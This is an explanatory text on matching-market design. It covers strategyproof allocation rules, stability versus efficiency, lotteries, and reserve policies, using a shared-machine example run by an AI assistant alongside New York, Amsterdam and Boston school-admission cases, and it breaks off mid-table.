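All three proofs come down to one idea. The other claimants' reports, together with the priorities, determine a set of goods that a claimant could get. This set is her *menu*. Her own report can only pick something from it, and a strategyproof rule gives her the item she ranked highest. If Mᵢ(P₋ᵢ) is claimant i's menu when the others report P₋ᵢ, then

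φᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) = the good in Mᵢ(P₋ᵢ) that Pᵢ ranks highest.

Any rule of this form is strategyproof, because a lie cannot add anything to the menu and can only lead to a worse choice from it. Conversely, every strategyproof rule has this form. If the others' reports are fixed, claimant i's menu is everything she could get by submitting some ranking. Her honest report must get her the best item on that menu, since otherwise she could gain by submitting a different ranking.

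The table gives the menus on the shared machine when the other two people are honest.

| | Ana's menu | Ben's menu | Chloe's menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship (Ben, Ana, Chloe) | afternoon, night | morning, afternoon, night | night |
| Deferred acceptance | morning, night | afternoon, night | night |
| Top trading cycles | morning, afternoon, night | morning, afternoon, night | night |

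Immediate acceptance fails this test. Ben's menu is the same as under deferred acceptance, but his honest ranking gets him the worse of the two slots on it.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, propose explaining a rule to a participant by first using the other people's reports to work out her menu, and then using her own report to choose from it. They give such descriptions for both deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. For top trading cycles, the description also proves that the usual version of the rule is strategyproof, and they show that no such description can do the same for deferred acceptance.

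The shared machine example suggests why the two rules might differ. Under top trading cycles, the allocator can leave Ana out until the others have made every trade they can without her. Her menu is whatever remains, and the wait doesn't change anyone's result. Under deferred acceptance, one application can set off a series of rejections. Chloe seems to have the morning in the first round, but her application pushes Ben to the afternoon. Ben then pushes Ana to the morning, where she displaces Chloe. Working out whether the morning is on Chloe's menu means following the whole chain.

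Menus also give an assistant a simple way to explain its decisions. It can tell Ana that she could have had the morning or the night and that she ranked the morning higher. She can check how she ranked them, but she has to trust the assistant that those were her options. Such explanations might help people rank honestly, since more than a quarter of participants in the Michigan experiment misreported under deferred acceptance even though honest ranking was safe.

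A manager cannot confirm strategyproofness from a log of results, because it depends on what would have happened if people had sent different rankings. If the rule is a program, she can test those alternatives. When three people each rank three slots, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible sets of rankings, and in each set every person could have sent five other rankings. A complete test for one set of priorities therefore takes 216 × 3 × 5 = 3,240 comparisons, which a computer can do easily. Larger problems soon have too many combinations to check, so the manager has to rely on the proof that the rule is strategyproof and on the program following the rule.

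### When both sides have preferences

Deferred acceptance makes honest ranking safe for the people who apply. That is enough for the shared machine, since time slots have no preferences. But suppose two technicians, Dora and Emil, can each train one colleague, and they submit rankings too. Ana prefers Dora and Ben prefers Emil, but Dora prefers Ben and Emil prefers Ana. All four would rather have either partner than none.

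There are two stable pairings. Putting Ana with Dora and Ben with Emil gives both colleagues their first choice, while putting Ana with Emil and Ben with Dora gives both technicians theirs. A stable rule has to pick one of the two:

- If it picks the pairing that the colleagues prefer, Dora can claim that she is willing to train only Ben. The other pairing is then the only stable one, so she gets him.
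- If it picks the pairing that the technicians prefer, Ana can claim that she is willing to work only with Dora, and she gains in the same way.

So no stable rule can make honesty safe for all four of them. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved this theorem using an example with three people on each side, where nobody can refuse a partner. He noted its resemblance to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. He also showed how far a designer can reduce the incentive to lie. If the colleagues apply and the technicians accept or reject, honesty is safe for every colleague, and no technician can gain by lying about her first choice.

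Institutions that take several people have even more opportunities to act strategically. Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson cite a later result of Roth's that no stable rule makes honesty the best policy for every school when some schools have more than one place. Schools can also gain by underreporting how many places they have. Under New York's old admissions system, which was not stable, a school with room for 100 new pupils might declare only 40 places and fill the other 60 on its own.

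Departments that use the same AI allocator every day will probably behave similarly if they can revise their priorities or decide each morning how much machine time to declare, because they will have many chances to learn what works. For college admissions, Roth suggested confining the incentive to lie to the colleges, whose preferences are easier to check because they often rest on grades or exam scores and can be challenged in court. The equivalent for a shared machine is to write the priorities down in advance and take the available hours from the machine's own records.

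### Groups that misreport together

Strategyproofness does not rule out gains from coordinated misreports. A stricter property, which Sönmez and Ünver call coalitional strategyproofness, requires that no group can misreport to help at least one member without hurting any other. Serial dictatorship has this property, and so does top trading cycles in the housing market.

Under deferred acceptance, a person can sometimes help others by lying about her ranking, without changing her own assignment. Suppose Chloe falsely ranks the night slot first. Ana and Ben then face no competition for their first choices, so Ana gets the afternoon and Ben gets the morning. Chloe works at night, as she would have if she had ranked honestly. Roth gave a similar example.

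The proof for deferred acceptance used only one fact about the liar, that she was among those who gained. It therefore also rules out a group of liars who all gain. If a group's lies help any of its members, at least one other member must have lied without gaining.

People who meet only once have little reason to do such favours, but colleagues who share a machine every day can return them. Chloe might offer to rank the night first all week if Ana or Ben covers one of her nights the week after. Under serial dictatorship and top trading cycles, such a favour has to leave somebody worse off on the day, but the theorem about coalitions covers only one allocation at a time, so people can still make that bargain if the return is good enough.

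None of this has to cause harm, and Chloe's favour leaves everybody at least as well off on the day. But in the assistant's records, she appears to like working at night. If the assistant later uses those records to predict what she wants, or the operator uses them to decide whether to buy a second machine, they will draw the wrong conclusion.

### Lists that are too short

The guarantee for deferred acceptance also assumes that claimants can rank everything they would accept. Many school systems do not allow this. New York lets pupils rank up to twelve programmes, and Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson report tighter limits, typically three, for elementary schools in countries including Estonia, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden.

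Suppose the assistant lets each person list only two slots. If all three colleagues list their true top two, deferred acceptance gives Ana the morning and Ben the afternoon. Chloe gets nothing, and the night slot goes unused. She would have done better to list the night, but she would have had to predict the other two reports to know that.

If the limit is one slot, everyone applies exactly once, and deferred acceptance becomes the same as immediate acceptance. Ben can again do better by misreporting his preference. If he honestly lists the morning, he loses it to Chloe and gets nothing, but if he lists the afternoon, he gets it.

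Once a claimant has decided which goods to list, she still can do no better than to rank them in her true order, so her only strategic choice is which goods to leave out.

Software seldom has a good reason to limit how many options people can rank. A limit can still arise by accident when people write to an assistant in ordinary language. Someone who asks for the morning, or failing that the afternoon, has submitted a list of two. The assistant should ask whether she would accept the night slot rather than treat her silence as a refusal. Otherwise, regular users will learn which slots they can win and stop mentioning the others, and the operator will see less demand for the morning than there is.

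### The same claimants every day

All the theorems in this section concern a single allocation. They show that a claimant cannot improve today's result by lying, but a claimant who will return tomorrow also cares whether today's report affects tomorrow's slot.

In university housing, one year's allocation carries over into the next. In the system that Sönmez and Ünver describe at Duke, Michigan and several other American universities, students who already have a room can keep it or enter the lottery. Those who enter give up their room and might end up with a worse one, so some who would like to move stay where they are. An alternative called "you request my house, I get your turn" removes that risk. When somebody requests an occupied room, its tenant moves ahead of that person in the order and chooses first. If tenants' requests form a loop, each tenant gets the room she requested. No tenant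 ends up worse off than in her current room, and the rule is efficient and strategyproof.

But the proof takes the rooms students currently occupy as given, so it shows only that honest ranking is safe within a single year. Over two years, a new student might have reason to choose a popular room she does not particularly like, because somebody near the front of the order will probably ask for it the next year, and she will then get to choose before that person.

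Linking one day with the next is more tempting with the shared machine. If priorities and preferences stay the same, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles both give Chloe the night every day, and a reasonable manager would want to make this up to her. Suppose the assistant switches to serial dictatorship and lets whoever gets her stated last choice on one day choose first on the next.

That rule rewards lying. Suppose Ben chooses first today, then Ana, then Chloe, and just for today Chloe would rather work at night than in the afternoon. Ben takes the morning and Ana takes the afternoon, so Chloe gets the night whatever she writes. She gets no compensation if she honestly ranks the night second, but if she ranks it last, she gets the first choice tomorrow.

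The assistant could instead compensate whoever works at night, regardless of the preference she stated. Chloe then gains nothing by pretending to dislike the night. But Ben might ask for the night when he badly needs a good slot the next day. That may be a sensible trade, but the assistant can no longer tell from his ranking which slot suits him best today.

A rotation fixed in advance avoids both problems. With serial dictatorship and unchanged preferences, six days are enough to use every possible order once.

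| Day | Order | Ana gets | Ben gets | Chloe gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben, Chloe | afternoon | morning | night |
| 2 | Ben, Chloe, Ana | night | morning | afternoon |
| 3 | Chloe, Ana, Ben | afternoon | night | morning |
| 4 | Chloe, Ben, Ana | night | afternoon | morning |
| 5 | Ben, Ana, Chloe | afternoon | morning | night |
| 6 | Ana, Chloe, Ben | afternoon | night | morning |

Everyone works two nights in six, and no reported ranking can change anyone's place in the order on a later day. But the operator gives up separate priorities for each slot. She could keep them by using deferred acceptance instead and rotating each slot's priority order, as long as she also sets the rotation schedule in advance.

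Even then, honesty is safe over the whole period only if two more conditions hold. First, what a claimant gets today must not change what she needs tomorrow, as it would if she had to continue an unfinished job the next morning. Second, the other claimants must not change their later reports in response to hers, either to return a favour or to punish her. The allocator can make this harder by keeping individual rankings private, although colleagues who share an office can still tell each other what they asked for.

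## What it costs to respect priorities and keep honesty safe

On the shared machine, deferred acceptance gives Ana the morning, Ben the afternoon and Chloe the night. Ana and Ben would each prefer the other's slot, and swapping wouldn't change Chloe's. But Chloe has higher priority than Ben for the morning, so the allocation would no longer be stable if they swapped.

Letting them swap anyway would not hurt Chloe, but people who expect such swaps have a reason to rank the slots differently.

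### How a harmless swap rewards a lie

Suppose the assistant runs deferred acceptance and then makes every exchange that everyone involved would welcome. Suppose also that Ana hates mornings, so her true ranking is afternoon, night, morning. Ben and Chloe rank the slots as before.

| Ana reports | Deferred acceptance | Deferred acceptance, then swaps | Top trading cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| afternoon, morning, night | Ana morning, Ben afternoon, Chloe night | Ana afternoon, Ben morning, Chloe night | Ana afternoon, Ben morning, Chloe night |
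| afternoon, night, morning | Ana night, Ben afternoon, Chloe morning | Ana night, Ben afternoon, Chloe morning | Ana afternoon, Ben morning, Chloe night |

If Ana is honest, she gets the night. No swap can help her, because Ben would give up the afternoon only for the morning, and Chloe has the morning and wants to keep it. If Ana falsely claims to prefer the morning to the night, deferred acceptance gives her the morning, and she trades it to Ben for the afternoon. Chloe, who would have had the morning if Ana had been honest, works at night instead.

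An example with the same structure led Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, to a general theorem. Write DAᵢ(P) for what deferred acceptance gives claimant i when the reports are P. Then no strategyproof rule φ satisfies

φᵢ(P) ≥ᵢ DAᵢ(P) for every i and P, and φⱼ(P) >ⱼ DAⱼ(P) for some j and P.

Their proof is short. Suppose such a rule exists.

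1. *It serves the same people as deferred acceptance.* Anyone who had a good must still have one, or she would be worse off. If the rule also served somebody new, it would have to hand out more units of some good than before. Deferred acceptance would then have left a unit of that good idle while somebody wanted it, which cannot happen in a stable allocation.
2. *Take a claimant who does better under the new rule.* Call her improved good s, and let her now report that she would accept nothing except s. Deferred acceptance cannot give her s, because then this report would have been a profitable lie under a strategyproof rule. So she gets nothing, and by the first step she gets nothing under the new rule either.
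3. *Now suppose that this report is the truth.* Under the new rule she gets nothing by being honest, but she would get s by submitting her earlier ranking. Lying pays, so the new rule is not strategyproof after all.

The proof does not assume that the new rule is stable, so it also applies to rules that ignore priorities. Serial dictatorship and top trading cycles are both strategyproof, so neither can improve on deferred acceptance for everyone. The last column of the table shows who is worse off under top trading cycles. Ana gets the afternoon whichever ranking she sends, so she has no reason to lie. But when she truly hates mornings, she trades away her priority for the morning slot, which she would never have used, and Chloe loses that slot to Ben.

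### Priority orders that never conflict

The conflict comes from the priority orders, and some sets of orders avoid it altogether. Ergin (2002), in *Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities*, identified which ones. With one unit of each good, a set of orders contains a *cycle* if there are three claimants i, j and k and two goods s and t such that

i ▷ₛ j ▷ₛ k and k ▷ₜ i.

The priorities for the shared machine contain a cycle. For the morning, Ana comes before Chloe and Chloe before Ben, while for the afternoon Ben comes before Ana. Ana and Ben could each use the other's priority, but Chloe can object to the trade because she comes before Ben in the morning. If goods have several units, a cycle also requires enough other people with high priority to take up the remaining units.

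Ergin's theorem is that deferred acceptance is efficient for every set of reports if and only if the orders contain no cycle. Narita (2021), in *Comment on "Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities"*, found that the original proof needed two corrections and gave another proof. When the orders contain a cycle, switching to a different rule does not help. As Klaus and Klijn (2006) put the result in *Fair and Efficient Student Placement with Couples*, the absence of cycles is necessary and sufficient for any rule to be both fair and efficient.

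The operator could remove the cycle by ranking Chloe last for the morning. Deferred acceptance would then immediately give Ana the afternoon and Ben the morning, and Chloe would have no claim against either of them. In general, when there is one unit of each good, avoiding cycles means that two people can swap places between priority orders only if nobody is ranked between them.

Few sets of priority orders meet this condition. With three people and three slots, only 42 of the 216 possible sets have no cycle. An operator who chooses each order for a separate reason, such as putting people with early deadlines first in the morning and people with long jobs first at night, will usually create a cycle without noticing. The condition is still worth checking before anyone submits a ranking, because a small change to the orders may remove a conflict that no choice of rule can remove.

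Joint requests make it harder to guarantee a fair and efficient rule. Klaus and Klijn studied couples who look for two positions together and found that priority orders without cycles are no longer enough. The orders must meet a second condition, on how close together they place the two members of a couple. The same problem could arise when two colleagues submit jobs that depend on each other to a shared machine.

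The same kind of condition determines when the choice between the two main rules matters. *On two competing mechanisms for priority-based allocation problems* (2004) proves that deferred acceptance and top trading cycles always produce the same allocation only if the priorities are free of cycles. Whenever deferred acceptance is inefficient, top trading cycles violates somebody's priority. It can also do so when deferred acceptance is efficient, as it does to Chloe when Ana hates mornings.

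### How much an efficient rule can respect

A manager who values efficiency more than priorities could choose serial dictatorship, which ignores the separate priority orders, or top trading cycles, which makes some use of them. Abdulkadiroğlu and several co-authors published a theorem in 2020 that favours top trading cycles, and Che and colleagues give a proof. When there is one unit of each good, no other efficient and strategyproof rule avoids some of the priority violations under top trading cycles without adding new ones.

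In the shared machine example, top trading cycles violates only one priority, Chloe's claim to the morning. Another efficient and strategyproof rule that violates priorities only where top trading cycles does could therefore violate only that claim.

With the original rankings, Ana has the highest priority for the morning, so the rival rule must give her the morning or something she likes better. For the same reason, Ben must get the afternoon or better. They therefore take both slots, and efficiency requires that each gets the one they prefer. Now suppose Ana ranks the night second. The rival rule must still give her the afternoon, since otherwise she could get it by reporting her original ranking. Ben must get the morning, because if he got the night instead, he would have justified envy of Ana. The rival rule therefore gives the same result as top trading cycles in both cases.

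The theorem does not show that top trading cycles produces the fewest violations. Giving Ana the afternoon, Chloe the morning and Ben the night would also violate exactly one priority, Ben's for the afternoon. The theorem does not rank these two allocations, because neither set of violations contains the other.

For goods with several units, such as schools, the known result is weaker. If preferences and priorities are random, top trading cycles is less likely to create justified envy than serial dictatorship in a random order. The advantage comes from people who have the highest priority for the good they want and take it without trading. People who get a good by trading with others needn't have any particular priority for it. Che and Olivier Tercieux found that in large random markets with one place per school, nearly everyone gets a place by trading with others, so the advantage disappears.

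They also proposed a compromise for large markets, a version of deferred acceptance that makes the provisional acceptances final whenever a claimant reaches a set number of applications, then restarts the count. With a suitable limit, and under their model's assumptions, substantial inefficiencies and substantial priority violations both become rare as the market grows, and an honest claimant gets close to the best result she could have had. The method may suit a city, but three colleagues are too few for this finding to offer them any assurance.

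### The size of the loss in New York

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, who had helped New York City redesign its high school admissions, used the rankings that about 78,700 eighth-graders submitted for 2006–07 to estimate how much efficiency a real system gives up.

Redesigning New York's school match required separating the priorities that schools chose from those that a lottery created. The schools treated many applicants as equals and used a lottery to decide among them. Deferred acceptance needs a strict order, so it protects a lottery number as firmly as a priority the schools chose. Suppose the operator of the shared machine had no view about who should come first for the morning, and a draw produced the order Ana, Chloe, Ben. Chloe would be ahead of Ben only by luck, so letting Ana and Ben swap would not override anything the operator cared about.

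Aytek Erdil and Haluk Ergin devised a procedure that finds such swaps. It starts from a stable allocation and looks for a ring of claimants in which each prefers the next one's good. Ignoring the lottery, no one else who would prefer that good to their own may have a higher priority for it. Everyone in the ring then moves, and the search begins again. The result is still stable under the original priorities.

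Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth averaged outcomes over 250 lottery draws. They first made the swaps that respect the schools' priorities and rankings, and then all the remaining swaps that help the pupils involved.

| Pupils in New York, 2006–07 | First choice | No place |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, separate lotteries | 29,850 | 5,427 |
| Deferred acceptance, one lottery | 32,105 | 5,613 |
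| One lottery, then swaps that respect priorities | 32,702 | 5,613 |
| All remaining swaps as well | 34,708 | 5,613 |

The first round of swaps would have given about 1,500 pupils, or 1.9%, a school they preferred. Stability alone would have allowed these swaps, but keeping honesty safe ruled them out. The second round would have helped about 4,300 pupils, or 5.5%, but broken stability. In Boston, the gains from both rounds would have been negligible.

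The second round looks much less attractive because it would have left nearly 34,900 pupils with a claim to a school that had admitted someone with lower priority there, about eight for every pupil it helped. More than 90% of these conflicts involved a type of programme that ranked applicants itself. In those cases, both the school and the pupil would have had a reason to bypass the official result.

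These figures also assume that families would have submitted the same rankings if they had known that swaps would follow. A family in Ana's position would have had a reason to change its ranking. Erdil and Ergin argue that families gain little by misreporting under their procedure, because a family that lies to get into one school gives up some chance of an even better one. Even so, 1.9% is a small gain for giving up simple advice to parents, especially after Boston's experience with strategic ranking.

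### One lottery or many

The choice of lottery affected how many New York pupils got their first choice more than the first round of swaps did. The city's officials thought it fairer to draw a new number for each pupil at each programme, so that one bad draw would not count against a pupil everywhere. The researchers recommended a single number for all programmes. Simulations using the first year's rankings convinced the officials by showing that a single number would give more pupils one of their top choices. In the 2006–07 data, it gave 2,255 more pupils their first choice.

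Separate lotteries do worse on first choices because they create cycles by chance. Suppose the operator of the shared machine drops all priorities and uses deferred acceptance with a lottery. If she draws one order for all three slots, the rule becomes serial dictatorship and nobody will want to swap. If she draws a new order for each slot, then in one draw out of six Ana will get the morning, one of the other two will get the afternoon, and both will want to swap. The only obstacle in those cases is that the third person drew a better number for at least one of the two slots.

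The single-lottery and separate-lottery versions are both strategyproof. With separate lotteries, a pupil who does badly in one draw gets a fresh chance in the next, so fewer pupils fall far down their lists. In New York, slightly more pupils got their seventh choice or better with a single lottery, but more got their eighth choice or better with separate ones. Pupils who care most about avoiding a bad school could reasonably prefer separate lotteries.

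### Amsterdam's parents ask to swap

Until 2015, Amsterdam's secondary schools used a variant of immediate acceptance. Popular schools held a lottery among the children who had ranked them first, and those who lost had to choose from the places left over. In 2015, the city switched to deferred acceptance so that families would not need to rank schools tactically. It used a separate lottery for each school, and families reacted when they could see the swaps they were missing.

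*Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015* (Gautier, de Haan and colleagues, 2015) reported that 1,949 of the 7,510 pupils missed their first choice. Of these, 739 could have moved to a school they preferred through swaps, some involving three or more children. For 614 of the 739, the new school would have been their first choice.

Two classmates could each prefer the other's school, but they were not allowed to swap. Parents found this hard to accept. The association of secondary schools, OSVO (2015), called their question about swapping understandable but replied that swaps between families would lead to injustice. More than thirty parents took the association to court that June.

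The judge sided with the schools because a swap would harm children higher on the waiting list for one of the schools involved, and because allowing swaps that year would make the system unusable in later years.

Gautier and colleagues illustrate the second reason with three boys. Henk and Kees each hold a place at the other's favourite school. Piet has the same favourite as Henk and a better lottery number there, but he listed an unpopular school second and ended up with it. Had he listed Kees's favourite second, he would have won a place there and could have traded it to Kees for his own favourite. Once parents expect swaps, they should list popular schools below their first choice, whether they like them or not, so the city could no longer tell them that an honest list was best.

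Although the association won in court, it lost confidence in the system and planned that autumn to bring back the old lottery. Parents were among those who objected. Groep bezorgde ouders ("group of concerned parents"), whose petition had 1,200 signatures, asked the city in the position paper *Geen loting, maar aangepaste matching voor middelbare scholen in Amsterdam* (2015) to keep deferred acceptance but switch to a single lottery. They noted that the judge had understood why swaps were impossible, but that this was hard to explain to families. They expected a single lottery to leave only two or three possible swaps. In late November the association gave way, and the city adopted the single lottery for 2016.

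| Amsterdam 2015, simulated | Separate lotteries | One lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| One of the top three | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| One of the top five | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Placed at random | 0.9% | 1.6% |

No rule could have given more than about 87% of the children their first choice, because the popular schools were 998 places short. The single lottery came fairly close to that limit, but nearly twice as many children would have gone to a school not on their list.

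Later research supports the decision not to return to the old system. In *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice*, De Haan, Gautier and colleagues (2023) used school records and a survey of preferences to compare the two systems in Amsterdam. They found that pupils' average welfare was higher under deferred acceptance because pupils made strategic mistakes under the old system. Disadvantaged and lower-ability pupils would benefit most from switching to deferred acceptance.

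The remaining complaint is about children who are placed at schools far down their lists. The city responded with a placement guarantee, and it also limited priority at a school to pupils who ranked that school first. The assignment rule itself was still strategyproof, but Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek (2020) pointed out in *Suggesties voor aanpassingen* that these two changes gave families room to rank schools strategically again.

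According to the University of Amsterdam, Mayesha Tasnim's thesis *One-Sided Matching Under Strategic Reporting* (2026) compares the city's lottery with *rank-minimising* matching, which aims to place pupils as high on their lists as possible overall. Rank-minimising matching gave better results on average, but knowing which schools were popular first choices was enough for applicants to gain by misreporting. For example, if all three colleagues sharing the machine ranked the slots in the same order, every allocation would have the same total rank. Any one of them could then be certain of getting the second-best slot by moving it to the top of her list.

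Tasnim also found that the placement guarantee may fail if many families adjust their lists to exploit it. In her survey of 140 parents, explaining the risks discouraged strategic ranking.

Her thesis also tests AI methods that learn an allocation rule from examples. These sometimes produced better matches than established methods while being harder to manipulate. This is compatible with the theorem of Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, which shows only that no rule can both guarantee that honesty is safe and improve matches for everyone. A learned rule can be hard but not impossible to manipulate, and it can raise the average by making some pupils worse off. But a city that adopted one could no longer promise parents that honesty was always best.

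### Asking Chloe to waive her claim

Onur Kesten (2010), in *School Choice with Consent*, proposed a rule meant to get the benefits of the swap with the consent of the person whose priority blocks it. The rule asks each claimant in advance whether she would waive a priority in cases where it cannot affect what she receives.

Chloe's claim to the morning is a case of this kind. Under deferred acceptance she holds the morning for two rounds, but her application starts the chain of rejections that ends with her own. She gains nothing by applying, and the other two each lose their first choice.

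Kesten's rule deals with this in three steps:

1. The allocator runs deferred acceptance and looks for claimants who held a good for a while, caused somebody else's rejection from it and later lost it themselves.
2. It takes the last such case in which the claimant has agreed to a waiver, and deletes that good from her list.
3. It runs deferred acceptance again with the shorter list, and repeats the process until no such case remains.

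With the morning deleted from Chloe's list, Ben gets the morning unopposed and Ana keeps the afternoon. Chloe applies for the afternoon, loses it to Ana and gets the night, as before. If she refuses to waive her claim, the assistant keeps the original result, and she still works at night. Kesten showed that, for any given set of reports, a claimant never does worse by consenting, and if everyone consents the result is efficient.

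The rule cannot be strategyproof, because it improves on deferred acceptance. Ana's earlier lie works here too. If she hates mornings and says so, Chloe keeps the morning and has nothing to waive. But if Ana pretends to prefer the morning to the night, she displaces Chloe in the first run, the assistant applies Chloe's waiver, and Ana gets the afternoon.

This weakens the promise made to Chloe. Her consent is harmless as long as the other reports stay the same, but it can give Ana a reason to lie. Without the waiver, lying would leave Ana with the morning, the slot she likes least, so she would do better to be honest and Chloe would keep the morning. With the waiver, Ana's lie succeeds and Chloe works at night. Ana has to know a good deal to attempt this, including whether Chloe has consented. A parent in a large school system would rarely know that much, but colleagues who see each other's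 rankings every week might.

At least one government has found this trade-off attractive. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024), a laboratory test of the rule, reports that the Flemish Ministry of Education has taken the first steps towards using the rule in Belgium.

### Complaints that an AI allocator can answer

When an AI assistant's allocation is stable, no claimant has a valid complaint under the published priorities. If Chloe or Ben asks why they didn't get the morning, the assistant can reply that Ana has it and comes before them. If Ana asks about the afternoon, it can reply that Ben comes before her. Once Ana and Ben have swapped, the assistant has no such answer for Chloe. It could only tell her that she would have worked at night anyway, which she can't check without the other people's rankings.

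A manager can verify stability, but not strategyproofness, from a single day's log. For each person, she checks that every slot the person ranked above their own is held by someone with higher priority. On the shared machine, this takes four comparisons. If a lottery settles ties, the allocator has to draw and record the numbers before it sees any rankings. Otherwise, it could later choose an order that justifies whatever allocation it made.

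The standard is only as good as the priorities, because an allocation can be stable under an order that puts the wrong people first. A complaint about the order itself needs a different answer. The operator may also decide that some claims should not count. Some economists have proposed a weaker form of stability that dismisses a complaint like Chloe's because pressing it would set off a chain of moves that left her without the slot anyway. An operator could publish that standard instead, but an allocator that always made the swaps it allows would again reward Ana's lie.

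An assistant may face a harder test after it has announced the slots. Ana and Ben might ask it together to let them swap. Both would be better off and nobody would be worse off that day, so an assistant that tries to be helpful would have good reason to agree. But if it agrees regularly, its rule becomes deferred acceptance followed by swaps, even if the published policy is different. The operator therefore needs to decide in advance whether to allow swaps. If she allows them, the assistant should stop telling people that an honest ranking is always their best choice.

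## How a priority order is written

In a stable allocation, the only justified complaint left is one about the priorities themselves. Suppose the operator of the shared machine replaces her three separate orders with a single order for all slots. Ana, Ben and Chloe all rank the night last, so whoever comes last in the new order works at night. This is true whether the operator ranks people by deadline, seniority or the alphabet, and deferred acceptance is stable and strategyproof in each case. The theorems take the order as given, so the operator has to make the ethical choice about who works at night when she sets the order.

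Economists were slow to examine this part of the system. Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, recalls that he and his co-authors seldom questioned an institution's priorities before the early 2010s, because they assumed that the priorities reflected the policy it intended. In his method, also called minimalist market design, the designer first finds out what the people responsible for an institution are trying to achieve, then checks whether the existing procedure achieves it, traces any failure to its cause and changes only that. In Boston, the failure came from how officials had translated their policy into priorities.

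### Points, reserved shares and strict ranks

Suppose a hospital wants to give its staff some priority for a scarce drug, because staff who recover can treat others. It could add bonus points to their medical scores, reserve a share of the doses for them, or serve all staff before anyone else.

The table compares how many doses these methods give to staff and to others in an example with 100 staff and 100 other patients. Each group has one person with each medical score from 1 to 100, and higher scores come first.

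| Preference for staff | 20 doses | 100 doses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 staff, 10 others | 50 staff, 50 others |
| 20 bonus points | 20 staff, 0 others | 60 staff, 40 others |
| 30% of doses reserved, filled last | 13 staff, 7 others | 65 staff, 35 others |
| Staff before everyone else | 20 staff, 0 others | 100 staff, 0 others |

The bonus looks moderate when there are 100 doses, but with only 20 it shuts out everyone else, because 20 staff members score above 100 and no other patient can. Task forces in Minnesota and New York met this problem when they wrote guidelines for rationing ventilators. Both wanted to give some weight to people who could help save other lives. The Minnesota group feared that essential personnel would use "most, if not all, of the short supply of ventilators", and New York's had the same worry. Sönmez reports that both groups gave up on the idea altogether.

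Points let an allocator weigh several considerations at once. Chicago's selective high schools, for example, give equal weight to a standardised test, school grades and an entrance test, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson describe. But whoever sets the points also sets an exchange rate between the considerations. In one Chinese city, pupils who scored up to 10 points below a high school's cutoff could still get in by paying about 3,333 yuan a year instead of 1,600, so the missing points cost a family about 1,733 yuan a year. A score that combines medical need with public service also sets a rate between the two, even if nobody has stated it.

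Strict ranks don't require the operator to decide how much one kind of claim counts against another. An operator who lets the head of department book the machine first is ranking people by authority, and an assistant can apply that order by looking up job titles. The drawback is that the head's most trivial job then comes before Ana's most urgent one. Strict ranks make sense when the higher claim should win every time, as with a job needed to prevent an accident. They were harder to defend for Covid vaccines in 2020. Sönmez argues that the biggest difficulty was giving any group absolute priority over the rest, although the American debate was about which groups should come first.

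Reserved shares keep the balance between groups the same when supply falls. They also let each category rank people in its own way, so nobody has to decide how many points of medical need a year of service is worth. Categories don't have to favour the disadvantaged. Some New York schools, for example, aim to take 16% of their pupils from the strongest readers, 68% from the middle and 16% from the weakest. Using different orders for different categories can create the cycles that bring stability into conflict with efficiency. The designer must also decide which place someone takes if she qualifies for both a reserved place and an open one, a question that doesn't arise with points or strict ranks.

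### One hundred places, half of them reserved

*Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) uses an example to show how much the answer matters. A school reserves 50 of its 100 places for local children. A single lottery ranks 100 local and 100 outside applicants. Suppose locals draw 50 of the best 100 numbers.

If the school fills the reserved places first:

1. The 50 reserved places go to the 50 locals with the best numbers.
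2. The other 50 locals all have numbers in the bottom half of the lottery. They compete for the open places with all 100 outsiders, 50 of whom have numbers in the top half.
3. Those 50 outsiders take every open place. The school admits 50 locals and 50 outsiders, exactly as it would with no reserve.

If the school fills the open places first:

1. The 50 open places go to the 50 best numbers, which belong to 25 locals and 25 outsiders.
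2. The 50 reserved places go to the next 50 locals.
3. The school admits 75 locals and 25 outsiders.

The same reasoning works for other reserves. If R is the number of reserved places, the number of locals admitted is

reserved places first: the larger of 50 and R;
open places first: 50 + R/2.

If reserved places are filled first, any reserve of up to 50 therefore has no effect. A local child who would have won an open place takes a reserved one instead, and the open place goes to an outsider.

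Both orders can be reasonable. Filling reserved places first guarantees a minimum, which suits a school that wants at least 50 local children and does not mind how they get in. Filling them last gives locals 50 places on top of whatever they win in open competition. A school can also choose a middle option by filling 25 reserved places, then all the open ones, then the other 25 reserved places, which admits 62 or 63 locals.

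Many people expect the opposite, since being served first sounds like an advantage. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez asked 1,013 Americans to choose between pairs of reserve systems. Participants belonged to the favoured group in the experiment and earned money by choosing the system that gave them the better chance of admission. Misunderstanding was widespread, which could lead people to support a policy that does little for them.

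### How Boston lost its walk zones

Boston had adopted a split of this kind in 1999. Until then, children who lived within walking distance of a school had priority for all its seats. According to the policy document quoted in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013), officials feared that local children could fill entire schools if the city kept this rule after dropping racial guidelines. They cut walk-zone priority to half the seats, as a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and supporters of wider choice. The compromise did not settle the order in which to fill the seats.

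When the city switched to deferred acceptance in 2005, its programmers treated each school as two schools, a walk-zone half and an open half. Families still ranked whole schools, so the programmers had to decide which half a child applied to first, and they chose the walk-zone half. As a result, the reserved seats filled first, though Sönmez notes that the choice looked like a harmless technical detail.

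Dur and colleagues reran the 2009–12 admissions with the families' original rankings and lottery numbers. They could reuse the rankings because the rule was strategyproof. The table shows the share of applicants to the two kindergarten grades, K1 and K2, and to sixth grade who got a school in their walk zone.

| Walk-zone priority | K1 | K2 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seats | 46.2% | 47.2% | 39.1% |
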